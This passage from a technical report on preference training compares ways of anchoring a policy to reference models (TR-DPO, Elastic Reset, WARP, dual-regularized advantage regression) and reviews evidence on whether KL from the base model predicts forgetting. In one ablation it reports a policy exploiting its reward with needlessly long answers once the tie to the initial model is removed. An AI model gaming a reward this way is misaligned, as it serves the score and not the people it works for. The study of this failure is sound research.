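The gains of 9 to 15 points for DPO and IPO on the Base model are too large to be noise from the choice of prompts. They probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because the fixed-reference scores come from an earlier publication and the chosen α and τ scored best for DPO and IPO on this same benchmark. On Arena-Hard, hard updates with DPO raised the Base model's score by 4.3 points but did not improve the Instruct model's.

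The results for soft updates are harder to interpret. By the formula, a reference with α = 0.1 trails the policy by about nine steps, close to the average lag with a hard update every 16 steps (τ = 16). The two should therefore give similar results, but on the Base model α = 0.1 scored 17.2% and τ = 16 scored 26.4%. The soft reference may have moved more slowly in practice than the formula implies, for example because of rounding.

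#### Quality at equal KL

A moving reference lets the policy move further from the initial model, but so does a smaller β in ordinary DPO. To compare the two approaches, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β for both DPO and TR-DPO on the dialogue task and plotted quality against KL from the initial model. GPT-4 scored responses to 150 provocative prompts for coherence, correctness, detail, helpfulness and harmlessness. At small KL values, the methods scored about the same. At larger values, DPO got worse while TR-DPO kept improving and reached a higher peak.

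TR-DPO at β = 0.03 and DPO at β = 0.01 ended at the same KL, but TR-DPO scored clearly higher. It also gave more probability to both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data, which suggests that less probability had moved to text outside the data. This is the best evidence that updating DPO's reference does more than loosen the constraint, although it comes from one small model and an automatic judge. The TR-DPO paper mentions a schedule for β as another possible remedy but does not test one.

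Updating the reference did not visibly reduce the Llama models' general abilities. On MixEval, a mixture of knowledge and reasoning tests, the Base model averaged 64.8 before preference training, 71.2 after DPO and 71.3 after TR-DPO with hard updates. The Instruct model's averages were 74.7, 75.7 and 75.7. These averages hide inconsistent results on the mathematics problems in MATH. The Instruct model's score on them went from 61.0 to 65.2 with DPO, but to 51.6 with hard updates. With IPO, hard updates instead raised that score from 48.4 to 57.4.

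### Moving the weights back toward the initial model

Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, is almost the reverse of an anchor reset. It keeps a moving average of the policy's weights. At regular intervals, it replaces the policy with this average and then resets the average to the initial model. Because the average trails the policy, each reset undoes part of the policy's recent movement.

Experiments tested Elastic Reset on translating through an intermediate language, writing positive film reviews, and answering technical questions with a chatbot based on LLaMA-7B. The method reached higher reward with less drift in the same number of steps, and it beat all the baselines on the film reviews.

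A simple calculation shows when this limits total drift. Suppose the policy moves one unit per step in a constant direction, and the average keeps a share η of its old value at each step. If the policy starts a cycle at distance x from the initial model, then after n steps and a reset it is at

(1 − η^n) x + n − (1 − η^n) η/(1 − η)

With η = 0.99 and resets every 100 steps, this distance settles at about 102 units, and the policy swings between 102 and 202. With resets every 500 steps, the limit is about 61,000 units, which no ordinary run would reach. By the time of each reset, the initial model has almost no weight in the average, so the reset moves the policy back by only about 100 steps. The method's protection therefore depends on resetting while the initial model still has meaningful weight in the average.

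WARP (2024) anchors the policy to a moving average of itself, then interpolates the trained weights back toward the initial model. Suppose each round moves the weights by a distance d and the interpolation then moves them halfway back to a reference point. If that point is always the original model, total displacement approaches d over many rounds. If it is the model that began the round, total displacement grows by d/2 each round.

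### Penalizing distance from both models

An anchor to the initial model and one to the current policy can also work together, as in the games described earlier. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, do this with the objective

E[A(x, y)] − β (w KL(π ‖ π_0) + (1 − w) KL(π ‖ π_t))

where π_0 is the initial model, π_t is the current policy and w is the initial model's share of the penalty (the paper calls it α). The advantage A is the reward minus the policy's average reward on that prompt. The two penalties are equivalent to one penalty toward a blended reference, proportional to π_0^w π_t^(1−w).

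With exact optimization and a fixed reward, the moving penalty again changes only how quickly the policy approaches the optimum set by the fixed penalty. At β = 0.05 and w = 0.1, this optimum is the same as for a fixed anchor alone at β = 0.005. At w = 0, there is no fixed anchor, so the policy keeps moving.

The first test added both penalties to PPO for training on helpful dialogue, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge. Ordinary PPO beat the initial model in 80.9% of comparisons. PPO with both penalties won 88.4% without clipping and 90.4% with clipping.

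#### The regression method

The main method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), replaces the policy gradient with weighted supervised fine-tuning. It samples responses from the current policy and raises the log-probability of each one in proportion to

(π_0/π_t)^w exp(A/β)

up to a maximum weight of 20. The table shows how often the trained Qwen2-7B beat its starting point, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and three seeds per method.

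| Method | Summaries | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 72.9% | 80.6% | 82.9% |
| GRPO | 83.0% | 86.9% | 85.5% |
| Online DPO | 78.5% | 88.9% | 83.6% |
| DAR | 98.3% | 93.2% | 85.8% |

DAR's lead was large on summaries and negligible on harmless dialogue. The new loss accounts for part of the lead, because a policy-gradient version with the same two penalties became unstable and its reward collapsed. Comparing DAR with and without the moving anchor would provide better evidence about anchoring.

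The ablation of w comes closest to testing this. With β fixed at 0.05, lowering w steadily improved performance and made responses longer. At w = 0, the policy began to exploit the reward with needlessly long answers, and 8% of its responses had no end marker. The moving anchor alone did not prevent this failure, but adding a weak tie to the initial model did.

Changing β made little difference, possibly because the weights are capped. The algorithm rescales advantages to a standard deviation of 1, so at β = 0.05, before the policy has moved, any response more than 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap. At w = 0.1, a response one standard deviation above average keeps the maximum weight until its log-probability has risen by 170 nats. The tie to the initial model therefore restrains high-scoring responses only after extreme changes in log-probability, such as those that can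 build up over a very long answer.

He and colleagues also report that DAR earns more reward at a given KL than other methods, but they don't measure drift the same way for every method in their plots. For DAR, they plot the blended KL from the objective. A policy 100 nats from the initial model and 1 nat from the current one would appear at 10.9 nats when w = 0.1. The plots therefore don't show that DAR stays closer to the initial model.

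### Does KL from the base model predict forgetting?

The best-known evidence is from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal's *RL's Razor* (2025). They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. For each task, they ran dozens of configurations of supervised fine-tuning and of reinforcement learning (GRPO with no KL penalty), then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss of old ones, while supervised fine-tuning often matched that improvement but weakened the old skills.

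They then looked for a quantity that would predict the loss under any training method. Their R² of 0.96 for KL, cited at the start of this report, comes from a small network that had learned to classify images of digits and clothing. They retrained it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many different policies solved the task perfectly. Forgetting on the clothing images followed a single curve in KL for both training methods. For the language models, the same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71, leaving about 29% of the variation unexplained.

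In a further experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly accurate labeling of the digits was closest in KL to the original network and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The resulting network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. Choosing a nearby solution therefore reduced forgetting, rather than merely correlating with it, at least in the small network.

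The reinforcement learning runs forgot little without a KL penalty, so they don't show that one is necessary. *RL's Razor* attributes this to training on the policy's own samples, which mostly reweights responses the model already gives and so keeps it near the base model by default.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the penalty. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow instructions, answer general-knowledge questions or solve arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop in performance on other tasks, including two safety tests. GRPO with β = 0.05 and GRPO without a penalty had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions.

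Chen and colleagues instead credit training on the policy's own samples, and illustrate this with a policy that has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Fitting it to outside examples moved probability away from the old peak, whereas training on its own samples moved the new peak and left the old one almost intact. When the policy had only one peak, however, training on its own samples caused slightly more forgetting. In language models, supervised fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the current model generated fresh examples at the start of each epoch. Examples from the initial model alone weren't enough.

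These results are reassuring for reasoning runs that drop the penalty, but less so for other preference training. Both studies used rewards of 0 or 1 for success, and neither tested thousands of steps with a flawed reward model. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of responses, so it lacks the protection that fresh samples seem to provide. A moving reference doesn't restore that protection, because it changes the baseline for the log-ratios but not the responses.

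### Which designs limit total drift

The table gives the limits for an exact learner with a fixed reward between 0 and 1. "Total drift" means KL divergence from the base model.

| Design | Limit on total drift | Does it restrain each step or round? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 1/β nats | no |
| Annealed penalty | 1/β nats at the final β | no |
| Penalties toward the initial and current models | 1/(wβ) nats | yes |
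| Reference resets | k/β nats after k rounds, so no lasting limit | yes |
| Trailing anchor | none | yes |
| PPO clipping alone | none | yes |

With β = 0.05 and w = 0.1, the double penalty allows up to 200 nats of drift, which is too loose a limit to protect anything. A trailing anchor like Zhang and Ba's slows the policy but never stops it. Elastic Reset can limit the distance in weights if its resets are frequent enough, but this doesn't set a fixed limit in nats. DPO has no such limit even with a fixed reference, because its loss doesn't constrain responses outside the data, and TR-DPO doesn't add one.

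A developer also cannot track total drift by adding up the KL from each round. In the earlier example with three responses, that sum was less than half of the true figure. Measuring total drift requires keeping a copy of the base model.

The type of reward can affect drift more than the anchor does. If a program scores each response 0 or 1, the exact policy after unlimited resets gives only correct answers, in the same proportions as the base model did. Its KL from the base model is log(1/p), where p is the base model's success rate, or 2.3 nats for a prompt the base model solves one time in ten. Real training can move further from the base model by settling on a few of the correct answers. With a learned reward that ranks every response, the policy after unlimited resets gives only the highest-scoring one. If that response has 500 tokens and the base model's log-probability averages −1 nat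 per token, the KL is 500 nats.
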